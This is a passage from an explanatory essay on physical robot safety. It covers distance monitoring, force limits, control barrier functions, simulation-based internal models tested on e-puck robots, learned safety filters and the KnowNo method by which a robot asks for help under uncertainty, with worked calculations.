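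Many installations use a simple compromise. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes three zones around the robot: it runs at full speed while people are in the green zone, slows down when someone enters the yellow one and stops when someone enters the red one. A robot can also adjust its speed continuously. Solving the distance formula for the robot's speed, without the margin, gives the fastest it may go when the nearest person is at distance $S$:

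$$v_r \le -(v_h + aT_r) + \sqrt{(v_h + aT_r)^2 + 2a\,(S - v_hT_r)}.$$

The robot may travel at up to 0.77 metres per second when a person is one metre away, and up to 0.34 metres per second when the person is half a metre away. The lower limit also suits a blind corner where somebody might step out half a metre ahead, so the robot can deal with a hidden person without predicting whether anyone is there.

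The assumed 1.6 metres per second is a brisk adult walk, which is reasonable in a factory. In the worked example, a child running at 3 metres per second would need 2.15 metres of clearance from the robot instead of 1.31, while a patient shuffling along at 0.5 metres per second would need only 0.65 metres. A robot that measured the patient's speed could pass much closer without slowing down, provided that she didn't suddenly walk faster. Here the extra information makes the robot quicker at the same level of safety.

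Research on factory robots follows the same reasoning. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* argues that most safety improvements have made shared workplaces less efficient, which reduces their acceptance. It proposes distinguishing people from machines, so that a robot doesn't brake for a passing cart as it would for a worker.

### Power and force limiting

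*Power and force limiting* allows contact but restricts how much it can hurt. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 contains limits for 29 regions of the body, taken from the technical specification. It sets separate limits for *transient* contact, in which the body part can recoil, and *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot clamps it against something. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains that engineers derive a maximum speed from these limits and from the robot's mass and shape. Engineers must then measure the forces and pressures in the real installation.

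A robot that obeys such a speed limit doesn't have to detect people. But designers usually set the speed for the worst collision possible at a workplace, so each job again takes longer, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. The paper's framework uses trained image recognition to locate people's body parts and lets the robot speed up when all of them are far enough away. Hartmann and colleagues expect that fast applications will often do better with distance monitoring or physical separation than with force limits.

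The force limits may also fail to protect hospital patients. ISO wrote its standard for workplaces where only working adults are present, and the limits are based on pain thresholds. A push that barely hurts a mechanic could knock over a patient recovering from a hip operation, and the fall could injure them.

### Control barrier functions

Engineers can express "keep your distance" and many other limits in one mathematical form. They describe the robot's condition, such as its position and speed, by a list of numbers $x$. They then choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive while the robot is safely within its limits, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. This $h$ is a *control barrier function* if, in every condition, the robot has some command $u$ that satisfies

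$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin increases. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets small, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Control Barrier Functions* that, under some smoothness conditions, a robot that starts within its limits and always obeys the inequality will stay within them. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot outside its limits, obeying the inequality drives it back.

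Suppose the hospital robot heads for a parked bed and must stay at least half a metre away. If $d$ is its distance from the bed, the margin is $h = d - 0.5$. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the inequality limits its speed to

$$v \le 2\,(d - 0.5).$$

The robot may travel at 1.5 metres per second when it is 1.25 metres from the bed and at 1.0 when it is one metre away, and it must have stopped by half a metre. Ames and colleagues recommend using the rule as a filter that changes the planner's command as little as possible. If the planner commands 0.8 metres per second at one metre from the bed, the filter leaves the command unchanged. If the planner commands 1.2, the filter reduces the speed to 1.0.

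This simple version assumes the robot can slow down as fast as the rule requires. The robot with worn brakes described earlier needs 107 centimetres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. If it started braking from that speed 1.25 metres from the bed, it would stop 32 centimetres past the limit.

For robots with limited brakes or motors, Ames and colleagues choose an evading manoeuvre $\beta$, such as hard braking or swerving, and compute where it would lead. The new barrier function is the smallest margin along that path,

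$$h(x) = \inf_{\tau \ge 0}\ \rho\big(\phi_\beta(\tau, x)\big),$$

where $\phi_\beta(\tau,x)$ is the predicted condition after the robot has carried out the manoeuvre for a time $\tau$, and $\rho$ is the margin in that condition. The robot therefore counts as safe only while it still has a way out. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) adds a requirement about where the predicted path ends. It must finish in a set of conditions in which a backup controller can keep the system indefinitely.

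A robot that computes such paths predicts the consequences of its own actions, so it has an internal model in the sense used here. Control barrier functions are therefore weaker evidence against Winfield's argument than fences are. However, Ames and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes work out the prediction in advance as a formula. The robot then only has to put its current speed and distance into that formula and doesn't need an internal model itself.

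### What these methods must register

None of these methods works without any information. Each also relies on facts that the designers settle before the robot starts work.

| Method | What the system registers during work | What the designers settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fence and interlock | Whether the gate is shut | How far the arm can reach |
| Power and force limiting | The robot's own speed or force | The robot's mass and shape, and the limits for each body region |
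| Speed and separation monitoring | The distance to the nearest person and the robot's own speed | Reaction time, braking ability and the person's assumed speed |
| Control barrier function | Every quantity on which the margin depends | The limits, and how commands change the robot's condition |

On Endsley's scale, the information in the middle column mostly belongs to Level 1, perception. There is almost no comprehension, because a simple distance monitor treats a suitcase and a visitor the same way. The designers do the projection once, for all cases, by pessimistically assuming that anything the sensor detects might walk straight at the robot at 1.6 metres per second, so the robot does not need to work out where a particular visitor is going.

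A robot that relies on a forecast fixed in advance keeps using the old numbers even if a child runs or its brakes wear out. Its braking ability is the value most likely to change unnoticed. The robot could monitor its own brakes, or a technician could test them every Monday, though the technician would detect wear less quickly.

Designers thus have some choice in how much awareness to build into the machine. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* considers three designs for one task, fastening collars to an aircraft fuselage. One uses a fence, another uses fixed sensors, and the third uses an autonomous robot with a safety zone that changes as it works. The designs differ in how people and robots can share the work, since the fence prevents a worker from helping at the same spot.

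### When stopping adds to the danger

Stopping, slowing down and keeping distance all depend on a safe state, which some robots don't have:

- A *walking robot* falls if its power fails. One that is 1.7 metres tall can land on somebody 1.7 metres away, who would be well outside the 1.31 metres calculated above.
- A *drone* that switches off its motors ten metres up hits the ground about 1.4 seconds later at 14 metres per second. If it was moving forward at 5 metres per second, it lands some seven metres further on.
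- A *vehicle that stops in a live lane* becomes an obstacle. A driver behind it at 90 kilometres an hour, who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 90 metres to stop. Pulling over isn't always safe either, and one driverless car made a pedestrian's injuries worse by doing so after a collision.
- A *robot holding a load or a person* may drop them if it loses power. If its brakes lock instead, it may leave a patient hanging in a sling when she urgently needs to lie down.

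Stopping can be unsafe even for a factory arm. If it stops while pressing a worker's hand against a table, the hand stays trapped. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has clauses on holding position, loss of power and moving a robot without drive power. It excludes airborne robots and the lifting of people. It also excludes hygienic requirements and nuclear sites, so an exclusion doesn't necessarily mean that a robot has no safe state.

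Engineers can often create a safe state by giving a robot wheels instead of legs, fitting a parachute to a drone or adding brakes that hold a load when the power fails. A walking robot can crouch before it switches off, but it must keep sensing and correcting its tilt until it has finished crouching, and it can't do that after a sudden power cut.

In some jobs, a robot has to complete a movement to stay safe. Ames and colleagues simulated DURUS, a two-legged robot, walking across stepping stones. Missing a stone by a few centimetres would have made it fall, and it could not just stop with one foot in the air. Their controller used two barrier functions to keep the swinging foot inside one imaginary circle and outside another, which guided it onto the next stone. A real robot would also have to find the stones with its own sensors, which the simulated robot did not have to do.

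### A standard for robots that balance

ISO has begun a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. According to the proposal, as reported by the British standards body BSI, no ISO safety standard for these robots existed or was in preparation. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excluded them, and ISO 10218 didn't address the risks of mobility.

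The standard is still at an early stage. ISO had a working draft in June 2025, and a year later it listed a committee draft and had started consulting its members. The draft must still pass the enquiry and approval stages before publication. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so the finished standard will not apply to a humanoid robot in a hospital corridor. A second part, on integrating the robots into applications, is to follow separately.

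### How much awareness a missing safe state requires

A robot without a safe state has to keep acting, and to act well it must keep using information about its own condition. This makes the case for awareness stronger than it is for robots that can stop safely, but it doesn't by itself show that the robot needs an internal model. A balancing robot can measure its tilt many times a second and drive its wheels in the direction it is falling. This reactive control may be enough on a level floor with nobody nearby.

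Prediction is hard to avoid when every available action carries some danger. A drone with a failing motor could follow the fixed rule "descend where you are", which works over a field. Over a crowded car park, it would have to estimate which places it can still reach and who will be there when it arrives. A walking robot that is about to fall while standing between a patient and a wall has less than a second to make a similar choice.

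The practical claim therefore still holds where a robot has no safe state, or where moving slowly would defeat its purpose, as in the entrance hall at visiting time. Neither condition applies to the wheeled robot on its night round, which may need only a distance sensor, reliable brakes and a low speed limit.

Whether a hospital can use robots that can simply stop also depends on the building and the tasks. A hospital with lifts can use wheeled robots to take meals upstairs. If it wants a robot that can carry oxygen up the stairs during a fire, when the lifts are out of use, it has to accept one that can't simply stop.

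## Experiments with robots that model their surroundings and their own bodies

A low speed limit may be enough for a robot on its night round, but not for one that must cross a moving crowd in an emergency. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) built Winfield's consequence engine with the second kind of robot in mind and tested it against a reactive controller. Their experiment comes close to the ideal comparison, which would test the same robot with its internal model on and then off.

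### Six small robots in a corridor

The robots were e-pucks, wheeled research machines about seven centimetres across. One had to travel two metres along an arena 2.2 metres long and one metre wide. The other five played the part of people, and Blum and colleagues compare them to pedestrians absorbed in their phones. These five started in random places, drove straight at fixed speeds and turned away only when their infrared sensors detected a wall or another robot a few centimetres off.

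In one condition, the travelling robot used the consequence engine. In the other, it drove straight for the far end and relied, like the other robots, on its infrared sensors. Each pair of runs began from the same positions, and the experimenters assigned the six robots to their roles by lot so that one robot's quirks wouldn't favour either condition. They did 54 runs of each condition with real robots and 88 in simulation. They counted the travelling robot as in danger whenever another robot was within 22 centimetres of it, and their main measure was the share of the run it spent in danger.

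The engine repeated four steps about twice a second:

1. *Track.* A motion-capture system measured the position and heading of every robot.
2. *Simulate.* For each possible action, such as "head for this point in the corridor and avoid obstacles on the way", a simulator ran a copy of the arena about ten seconds ahead. The copies of the other robots turned away from the walls and from each other, as the real ones would.
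3. *Score.* Each action had a base value, which was higher for points near the goal and near the middle of the corridor. An action lost a large penalty if the simulation brought another robot within 22 centimetres.
4. *Choose.* The robot took the action with the highest score.

The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or 30 actions of ten seconds each. To save computing time, the engine ignored targets and robots outside an "attention area" that reached further ahead of the robot than behind it. In the real runs it simulated about nine actions per cycle.

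The penalty was typically 100 times the largest base value. If $s(a)$ is the base value of action $a$, its final score was

$$s'(a) = \begin{cases} s(a) & \text{if no robot comes too close,}\\ s(a) - 100\,s_{\max} & \text{if one does.}\end{cases}$$

This works well as long as at least one action is safe. If every action is dangerous, they all lose the same amount, and the robot heads for the goal as it would if there were no danger. With Winfield's earlier scale from 0 to 10, the robot would at least have picked the least dangerous action.

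### How far ahead to look

A robot that looks only a second ahead sees trouble too late to avoid it. At its top speed of 0.1 metres per second, an e-puck needs several seconds to get out of another's way. But looking too far ahead causes a different problem, because almost any path through a crowd leads to a close encounter eventually. Suppose that on any given path another robot comes too close once every ten seconds on average, and that the nine simulated paths are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of them stays clear for $T$ seconds is then

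$$1 - \left(1 - e^{-T/10}\right)^9.$$

That is 98 per cent for ten seconds, 37 per cent for 30 seconds and 2 per cent for a minute, so a robot that required a clear minute would rarely find a safe action.

Blum and colleagues therefore let the engine vary how far ahead it simulated, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. When an action looked safe, the engine simulated it 50 per cent further ahead the next time. When it looked dangerous, the engine cut the time by 20 per cent and immediately ran the simulation again. The shortened simulation can end before a close encounter predicted nine seconds ahead, so the robot deals with the encounter later, when the prediction is better.

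Forecasts also get less accurate with distance. The experimenters compared simulated paths with real ones and found that the error grew steadily, probably because the motion-capture system's coordinates were rotated by about three degrees. A three-degree rotation shifts the predicted position by five centimetres after a metre of travel, which is nearly a quarter of the safety distance. Frequent updates helped because the forecast became more accurate as two robots approached each other.

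Earlier studies by Birger Johansson and Christian Balkenius, which Blum and colleagues cite, also found that an intermediate prediction time works best. They found that anticipation improves navigation in complex tasks, while a purely reactive robot can do better in simple ones. This fits the contrast between the hospital at visiting time and on the night round.

### What the engine gained and what it cost

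| Average per run | Reactive, real | Engine, real | Reactive, simulated | Engine, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Time to reach the goal | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Actions simulated per cycle | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

The real robot took 61 per cent longer and travelled 37 per cent further with the engine than without it. Its time in danger fell from roughly five seconds per run to about two thirds of a second, so the longer runs don't explain the drop in the percentage of time it spent in danger.

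Winfield's popular account of the experiment, Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018), reports no danger when the engine was used. That is nearly true of the simulated runs but not of the runs with real robots, where some danger remained even though the engine had a copy of the program that every other robot was running. In simulation, the forecasts were almost perfect because the same program produced both the forecasts and the events. The experimenters also discarded the 10 to 20 per cent of simulated runs in which a robot got stuck on a wall or another robot.

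### What the corridor experiment leaves open

The two conditions differed in sensing range as well as prediction. Motion capture gave the engine the position of every robot in the arena, while the reactive robot's sensors reached only a few centimetres, so it couldn't detect most of the danger it was scored on. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from predicting and how much from seeing further. A third condition would separate the two effects by giving a reactive robot the same positions and having it steer away from anything within, say, 40 centimetres.

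The safety distance of 22 centimetres also favoured the engine. For the reactive robot, time in danger rises almost in proportion to the safety distance, because more passers-by enter a larger circle. The robot with the engine can avoid nearly all danger as long as its circle fits through the gaps between the others, but fails abruptly once it doesn't. Blum and colleagues report that a preliminary study placed 0.2 metres just below that point, so they tested the engine close to the largest distance it could manage, where its advantage was greatest. The reactive robot would probably have done much better in the comparison with a safety distance of five centimetres.

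Being in "danger" in this experiment also doesn't mean being harmed. The reactive robot avoided actual collisions, according to Blum and colleagues, and it reached the goal sooner. Speed and separation monitoring, the main alternative to prediction, keeps a robot safe by having it stand still. The experiment's danger measure misses this benefit, because a stationary robot would count as in danger whenever another drove up to it. A hospital would want to know how often and how hard the robot bumps into people, and whether it gets the oxygen to the ward in time.

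The engine could predict the five other robots well because it had their program, but no such program exists for a patient with a walking frame. Blum and colleagues point out that researchers have described pedestrians on a pavement, and even crowds in a panic, with quite simple rules. They also say that human behaviour is vastly more complex than that of their robots, and that they didn't intend the work as a finished solution for robots among people. A robot without motion capture would have to find and track people with its own camera, which would leave less computing power for the simulator.

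The experiment is evidence that an internal model helps a robot that has excellent information about its surroundings, but not that the model is necessary.

### Keeping someone else out of a hole

Winfield also used real robots to test his thought experiment about the person walking towards a hole. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), he describes two e-puck robots on a table with a virtual hole. The experimenters gave the hole's position to only the first robot. The second, which stood in for the person, headed straight for the hole. The first had a consequence engine and the rule that puts the person's safety first. It left its own route and drove into the second robot's path, keeping it out of the hole every time.

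The rescue worked because the second robot had an avoidance reflex and turned away from the robot in front of it. A person looking at a phone might also turn away, or might trip over the robot.

The team then added a third robot, so that two stand-ins were heading for danger at once. They gave the rescuer no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write one. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, so it prevented 22 of the 66 falls. The videos showed that it failed so often because it started towards one robot, detected the other, turned round and arrived too late for either.

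Winfield says the rescuer clearly had time to save one of the stand-ins. Its forecasts were good enough for that, but it acted on each new forecast as if it had not already begun a rescue. A much simpler robot that always went for the stand-in on the left would probably have saved more of them. The remedy is a rule that makes the robot commit to a rescue, such as "don't switch unless the other action has become much better", which doesn't require a better model of the world.

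Humanoid robots hesitated as the e-pucks had. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports a repeat of the experiment with humanoids. In three of five trials, the rescuer changed course between the two robots it could rescue. He calls the robot "pathologically indecisive" and attributes this partly to its engine re-evaluating everything about once a second.

In some of the humanoid experiments, the rescuer improved its model of the other robot by first calling out "danger!" If it heard "ok, understood", it reclassified the other robot from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on. This check avoids a needless collision with a person who has already seen the hole, and it has little downside when there is time for an answer.

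### When both robots predict

In the corridor, only one robot had an engine. Winfield also describes five runs in which two robots with engines approached each other head-on, each predicting that the other would carry straight on. In four runs, one robot turned first and they passed without trouble. In the fifth, both turned into each other's path at the same moment, and they sidestepped back and forth, as people do on narrow pavements, before they got past.

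In a larger series of simulated trials, which Winfield reported in Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018), the dance occurred in 10% to 20% of trials. In one example, the robots got free only after each had turned five times. Winfield did not yet know what ended the impasse. Blum and colleagues had suggested that random noise would break the symmetry and warned that without noise, two such robots might never reach their goals or might end up in an unsafe position.

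The prediction is false because the model leaves out the fact that the other robot is also predicting. Adding this to the model doesn't obviously help, because each robot would then have to predict what the other predicts about it. A traffic rule such as "keep to the right" avoids the problem without any prediction. The robots could also broadcast their intended turns, which fits Deroy and colleagues' proposal that specialised machines share what they know. The problem is a practical one for a hospital that buys ten robots. If two of them meet head-on 100 times a day and one meeting in ten leads to a dance, there will be ten dances a day, and some will happen in front of a bed.

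### Robots that learn the shape of their own bodies

The e-pucks' engines contained a fixed model of the robot, written by engineers. If a wheel had begun to slip, the model would have been wrong and the engine wouldn't have corrected it. Other researchers have built robots that learn a model of their own body and revise it after damage.

*Resilient machines through continuous self-modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes the best-known early case, a four-legged, starfish-like robot with eight motorised joints that had to find out how its parts fitted together. The robot made a short movement, recorded how its body tilted and searched for body plans that would explain the readings. It then chose a movement for which the predictions from these plans differed most, since that would rule out the most plans. After 16 such movements, it used the best plan in simulation to work out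 how to walk. When the experimenters removed part of a leg, it repeated the process and found a new gait.

Winfield notes that this robot modelled itself but not its environment. It could detect that a leg was damaged, but it could not predict that its new gait would make it walk into someone.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues got a damaged six-legged robot walking again without diagnosing the damage. They first used a simulation of the intact robot to find and store about 13,000 good gaits, each with its predicted speed. After an injury, the robot tried the most promising gait and measured its speed. If the gait was slower than predicted, the robot lowered its predictions for similar gaits too and tried a different kind. It stopped when the best gait it had tried reached at least 90 per cent of the speed predicted for any other. The robot adapted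 in under two minutes to five kinds of damage, including a missing leg, and a robotic arm adapted to 14 kinds of broken joint.

This counts against the idea that a robot must know what is wrong with it to carry on. The robot never identified the broken leg. But it found gaits that still worked by physically trying them, which makes it partly a Skinnerian creature in Dennett's sense. A few bad steps don't matter in an empty laboratory, but a robot that lurches around a hospital corridor for two minutes in search of a better gait is a hazard. The safer response to a broken leg there is to stop, provided the robot can do so without falling over.

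Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025), in *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves*, replaced the special movements and tilt readings with a brief video of the robot moving. From the video, the robot learns a model that predicts where its body will be after a given command. If the camera later shows the body somewhere other than predicted, something has changed, and the robot can update the model and use it to plan. The method detected abnormalities and allowed the robot to recover from damage.

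A robot can use a similar comparison to find faults in other machines. Blum and colleagues cite work in which robots simulate how a neighbour should move and compare this with how it actually moves. In a hospital, one delivery robot could detect that another is taking too long to brake, even if the second robot's own sensors show no fault.

The experiments on damage measured whether the robot could walk or reach again, but none measured whether people nearby were safer. The safety benefit is clearest for machines that cannot simply stop, such as a drone with a damaged propeller. For a wheeled robot, knowing that its brakes are weak matters more than being able to keep driving.

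### A safe envelope that shrinks after a failure

ARCS, a research project at Delft in the Netherlands, aims to use this kind of self-knowledge to limit what a robot attempts. *Autonomous robots acting with common sense after failures*, the project's entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, calls the goal "Artificial Physical Awareness". A robot with this awareness knows its current *safe envelope*, the conditions under which its safe operation can be guaranteed. The envelope shrinks after a failure because the robot can do less.

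The hospital robot's brakes make a simple example. If the robot has a clear distance $d$ ahead and can slow down at a rate $a$, then, ignoring its reaction time, it can stop in time only if its speed satisfies

$$v \le \sqrt{2ad}.$$

With 75 centimetres of clear floor and healthy brakes that slow it by 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot's speed limit is 1.5 metres per second. If the brakes lose 30 per cent of their force, the limit falls to 1.25 metres per second. If the robot knows only that its brakes now slow it by between 0.9 and 1.2 metres per second squared, it has to assume 0.9 and keep below 1.16 metres per second. Poor knowledge of a fault therefore lowers the limit beyond what the fault itself requires, which is a reason to improve that knowledge.

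For a flying machine, the envelope depends on speed, height, tilt and rotation together, and the wind changes from one second to the next. CORDIS lists three reasons why nobody can yet use such envelopes in real time: sensors can't measure them directly; existing ways of computing them are too slow, ignore uncertainty, or both; and engineers have no control method that balances safety against performance as the envelope changes. The entry describes what the project will attempt and gives no experimental results.

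The proposal fits the car or drone better than the delivery robot, which could get much of the benefit from a brake test each morning that sets its speed limit for the day.

### A warehouse swarm that was told too much

More information about the surroundings and the body is not always an advantage, although the experiments above might suggest it is. In *A Framework for the Examination of Awareness in Artificial Systems*, Lee, Meertens and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of information together in a robot swarm that handles goods in a warehouse. The robots knew either which quarter of the area a box was in or its exact location, and they could either detect that they had a fault or diagnose it. The swarm with the more detailed information of both kinds was not the most efficient.

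One of the less informed swarms therefore did better than the best-informed one, so the extra detail must have hindered the latter. If every robot knows exactly where the nearest box is, several may head for the same one and get in each other's way, whereas a vague location spreads them out. A robot that diagnoses its fault may also lose time doing so, or withdraw because of a defect it could have worked with. Repeating the trial with different numbers of robots could distinguish these explanations, since a small swarm should avoid jams but still lose time to diagnosis.

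Diagnosis does have a purpose in swarms. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues, 2018) explains that a swarm can't always tolerate a partly failed robot that keeps taking part. If it still moves, it can mislead or obstruct the others, whereas a robot that has stopped completely is merely in the way. Sharing too much information can also be harmful. Researchers on the University of Sheffield's *Swarm Awareness project* found that robot swarms adapted better to changes when their communication was constrained.

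The result also shows a problem with how the project behind the study measures awareness. Bacciu, Ambriola and colleagues (2024), in *EMERGE*, hold that awareness cannot be measured directly. They propose measuring it by how much better or worse a system performs a task with a given capacity than without it. A capacity that slowed the swarm down would then count as negative awareness, even if it had given the robots true and detailed information. Scoring knowledge and performance separately, as in the corridor robot's profile, avoids this problem.

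Efficiency is also different from safety, since a robot that diagnoses weak brakes and takes itself out of service moves fewer boxes but hits fewer people. The e-puck with the consequence engine was also the less efficient of the two, taking 12 seconds longer per run. The warehouse result undermines the assumption that designers should add as much detailed awareness as possible, but it doesn't show that such awareness makes robots less safe.

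### Learned world models as safety filters

Writing a simulator by hand is feasible for six e-pucks in a bare arena. It is much harder for a tray of soup, a plastic bag or a blanket trailing from a trolley, because the equations are hard to write down and even failure is hard to define in terms of positions and distances. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) let the robot learn both how such things behave and what counts as failure from camera images.

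Their system compresses camera images into a list of numbers $z$, the *latent state*. A learned world model $f$ predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action $a$. A second learned component gives each state a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state looks like a failure, such as a spilled bag. The researchers trained the model on recordings of mixed quality, including successes, random movements and failures.

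A state can look fine and still be hopeless, like a tray that has already begun to tip too fast. To find such states, the system computes a value for each one:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value is the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it does its best from now on. Suppose the tray is tipping slowly, with a present margin of 0.3. Driving on leads to a spill, with a value of −1, and slowing down leads to a level tray, with a value of 0.6. Slowing down is better, and the smaller of 0.3 and 0.6 is 0.3, so the value is 0.3 and the robot can still save the soup. Now suppose the tray is tipping fast, with a margin of 0.1. No soup has spilled yet, but both actions lead to a spill, so the value is −1.

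The robot uses these values to filter actions. If an action proposed by its planner or a human operator would lead to a state with a value well above zero, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest value. This method resembles the control barrier functions that use a backup manoeuvre, except that the system learns the margin, the dynamics and the manoeuvre from data.

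It also avoids a weakness of the consequence engine. Blum's robot simulated each action as if the action would last the whole ten seconds, because trying every sequence of actions would have taken far too long. So an action could look dangerous even though a small turn five seconds later would have made it safe. The maximum in the formula lets the robot change its action at every later step. Most of the computing is also done before the robot starts work, so it doesn't have to finish 30 simulations in half a second.

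In hardware experiments, the filter supervised a Franka robot arm that handled a bag with loose contents and worked among objects that could topple. It kept the arm from spilling the contents or knocking things over, whether a learned program controlled the arm or a person steered it by hand. The results extend the case for internal models to hazards that a distance sensor cannot detect, such as spilling the contents of an open bag by lifting it too fast.

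In these tests, though, only objects were at risk, and the robot had recordings of the failures it was supposed to avoid. Researchers can't have robots injure patients to collect such recordings, so a hospital version would have to learn from mannequins, near misses and simulation. The values are also approximations. The formula would guarantee safety if $f$ and $\ell$ were exact and the system had solved it exactly, but with learned components none of these conditions holds.

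A filter of this kind can also be confidently wrong about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses this by estimating how uncertain the world model is about each prediction and treating highly uncertain states as failures to avoid, so that the robot returns to familiar situations. In simulation and on a robot arm, the filter detected possible hazards early and proposed safe actions that kept the robot in such situations. If the uncertainty threshold is too strict, however, the filter may forbid every action when a robot enters a newly furnished ward, as would have happened to Blum's robot if it had tried to look a minute ahead.

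## Tests of whether robots notice unfamiliar situations and recognise danger

A robot in a changing environment must detect when its own predictions are unreliable, which is part of what Meertens and colleagues call metacognitive awareness, and it must recognise when an ordinary scene is dangerous. A newly furnished ward looks unfamiliar to a delivery robot but may be safe, while a ward kitchen it has visited a thousand times may be dangerous today because somebody has left a hot pan on the stove with its handle within a child's reach. Researchers have tested these two abilities separately, and a robot can have one without the other.

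### A robot that asks which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that makes a robot ask a person when it isn't sure enough what to do. In the paper's example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, and the metal one could start a fire. The robot's planner is a language model, which can give wrong answers with high confidence, so its own confidence isn't a reliable measure of whether it is right.

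In KnowNo, the language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns each option a confidence between 0 and 1. A statistical method called *conformal prediction* determines how much confidence is enough:

1. Engineers collect $N$ example cases and label the right option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. They give each case a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model nearly overlooked the right answer.
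3. They choose an error rate $\epsilon$ that they can accept, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat{q}$. The brackets mean "round up".
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat{q}$. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks.

With 400 cases and an error target of 10 per cent, the position is

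$$\lceil 401 \times 0.9 \rceil = \lceil 360.9 \rceil = 361,$$

so the threshold is the 361st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.15. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.90, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

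The method works because the new case is just one more case of the same kind. If all 401 cases come from the same source, the new one's score is equally likely to land in any of the 401 positions. It is among the lowest 361 with a probability of 361/401, or slightly over 90 per cent, and the right option is then among those the robot keeps. In general,

$$P(\text{the right option is kept}) \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

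This holds even with a bad language model, because a bad model produces high scores, which lead to a lenient threshold, so the robot asks more questions. In one comparison using KnowNo, the older model GPT-3.5 planned as well as Google's PaLM 2 but needed help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for PaLM 2.

The 67 per cent comes from a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where Ren and colleagues set the error target at 15 per cent. The robot chose the right plan in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 62 per cent when it never asked. It completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, however, because a robot can choose the right bowl and still drop it. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, and it assumes that the robot has correctly identified the objects and can carry out the plan, and that the person answers truthfully.

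KnowNo is good evidence that a robot benefits from information about its own reliability, as long as somebody is there to help when it asks. But in a harder test, where a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, it asked for help in 92 per cent of trials, which would be too often for a porter with other work to do.

### Why the guarantee fails in a new ward

Suppose engineers calibrate the hospital robot on instructions from the surgical wards, and the hospital then sends it to the children's ward as well. One instruction in five is now of a kind missing from the 400 examples, and for those the right option passes the threshold only half the time. The robot keeps the right option in

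$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$$

of all cases. Its error rate has nearly doubled from 10 to 18 per cent, and nothing in the calculation warns anyone. The new scores come from a different source, so they no longer fall evenly among the old ones. This is distribution shift, and it is the normal condition of a robot in a changing environment.

Even without any shift, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. If one instruction in 20 is dangerous, the robot could get every dangerous instruction wrong and still meet the 90 per cent guarantee by getting 95 per cent of the harmless ones right.

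Engineers can correct for a shift they know about by recalibrating. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, labelling 400 single-step cases took about an hour and a half. That is practical when a robot moves to a new ward, but recalibration doesn't help if nobody has noticed the change. Ren and colleagues also corrected for a shift that the robot itself causes. What a robot sees at the second step of a task depends on what it did at the first, so the steps aren't independent. They therefore calibrated on whole sequences of steps, scoring each sequence by the lowest confidence assigned to a correct step, and proved that the guarantee then covers the complete task.

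*SAFECAST* (2026) aims to help a detector predict whether a robot is about to fail at its task when conditions differ from those in the training data. It adds contrast sets to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold, and leaves the robot's controller unchanged. Contrast sets are usually small variations on an example that change the right answer, such as a tray held firmly and the same tray held by one corner. Adding them should make the detector less dependent on accidental features of the training scenes. But engineers still have to think of the variations, so the detector can handle a wider, but still limited, range of conditions.

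### Telling the unfamiliar from the hopeless

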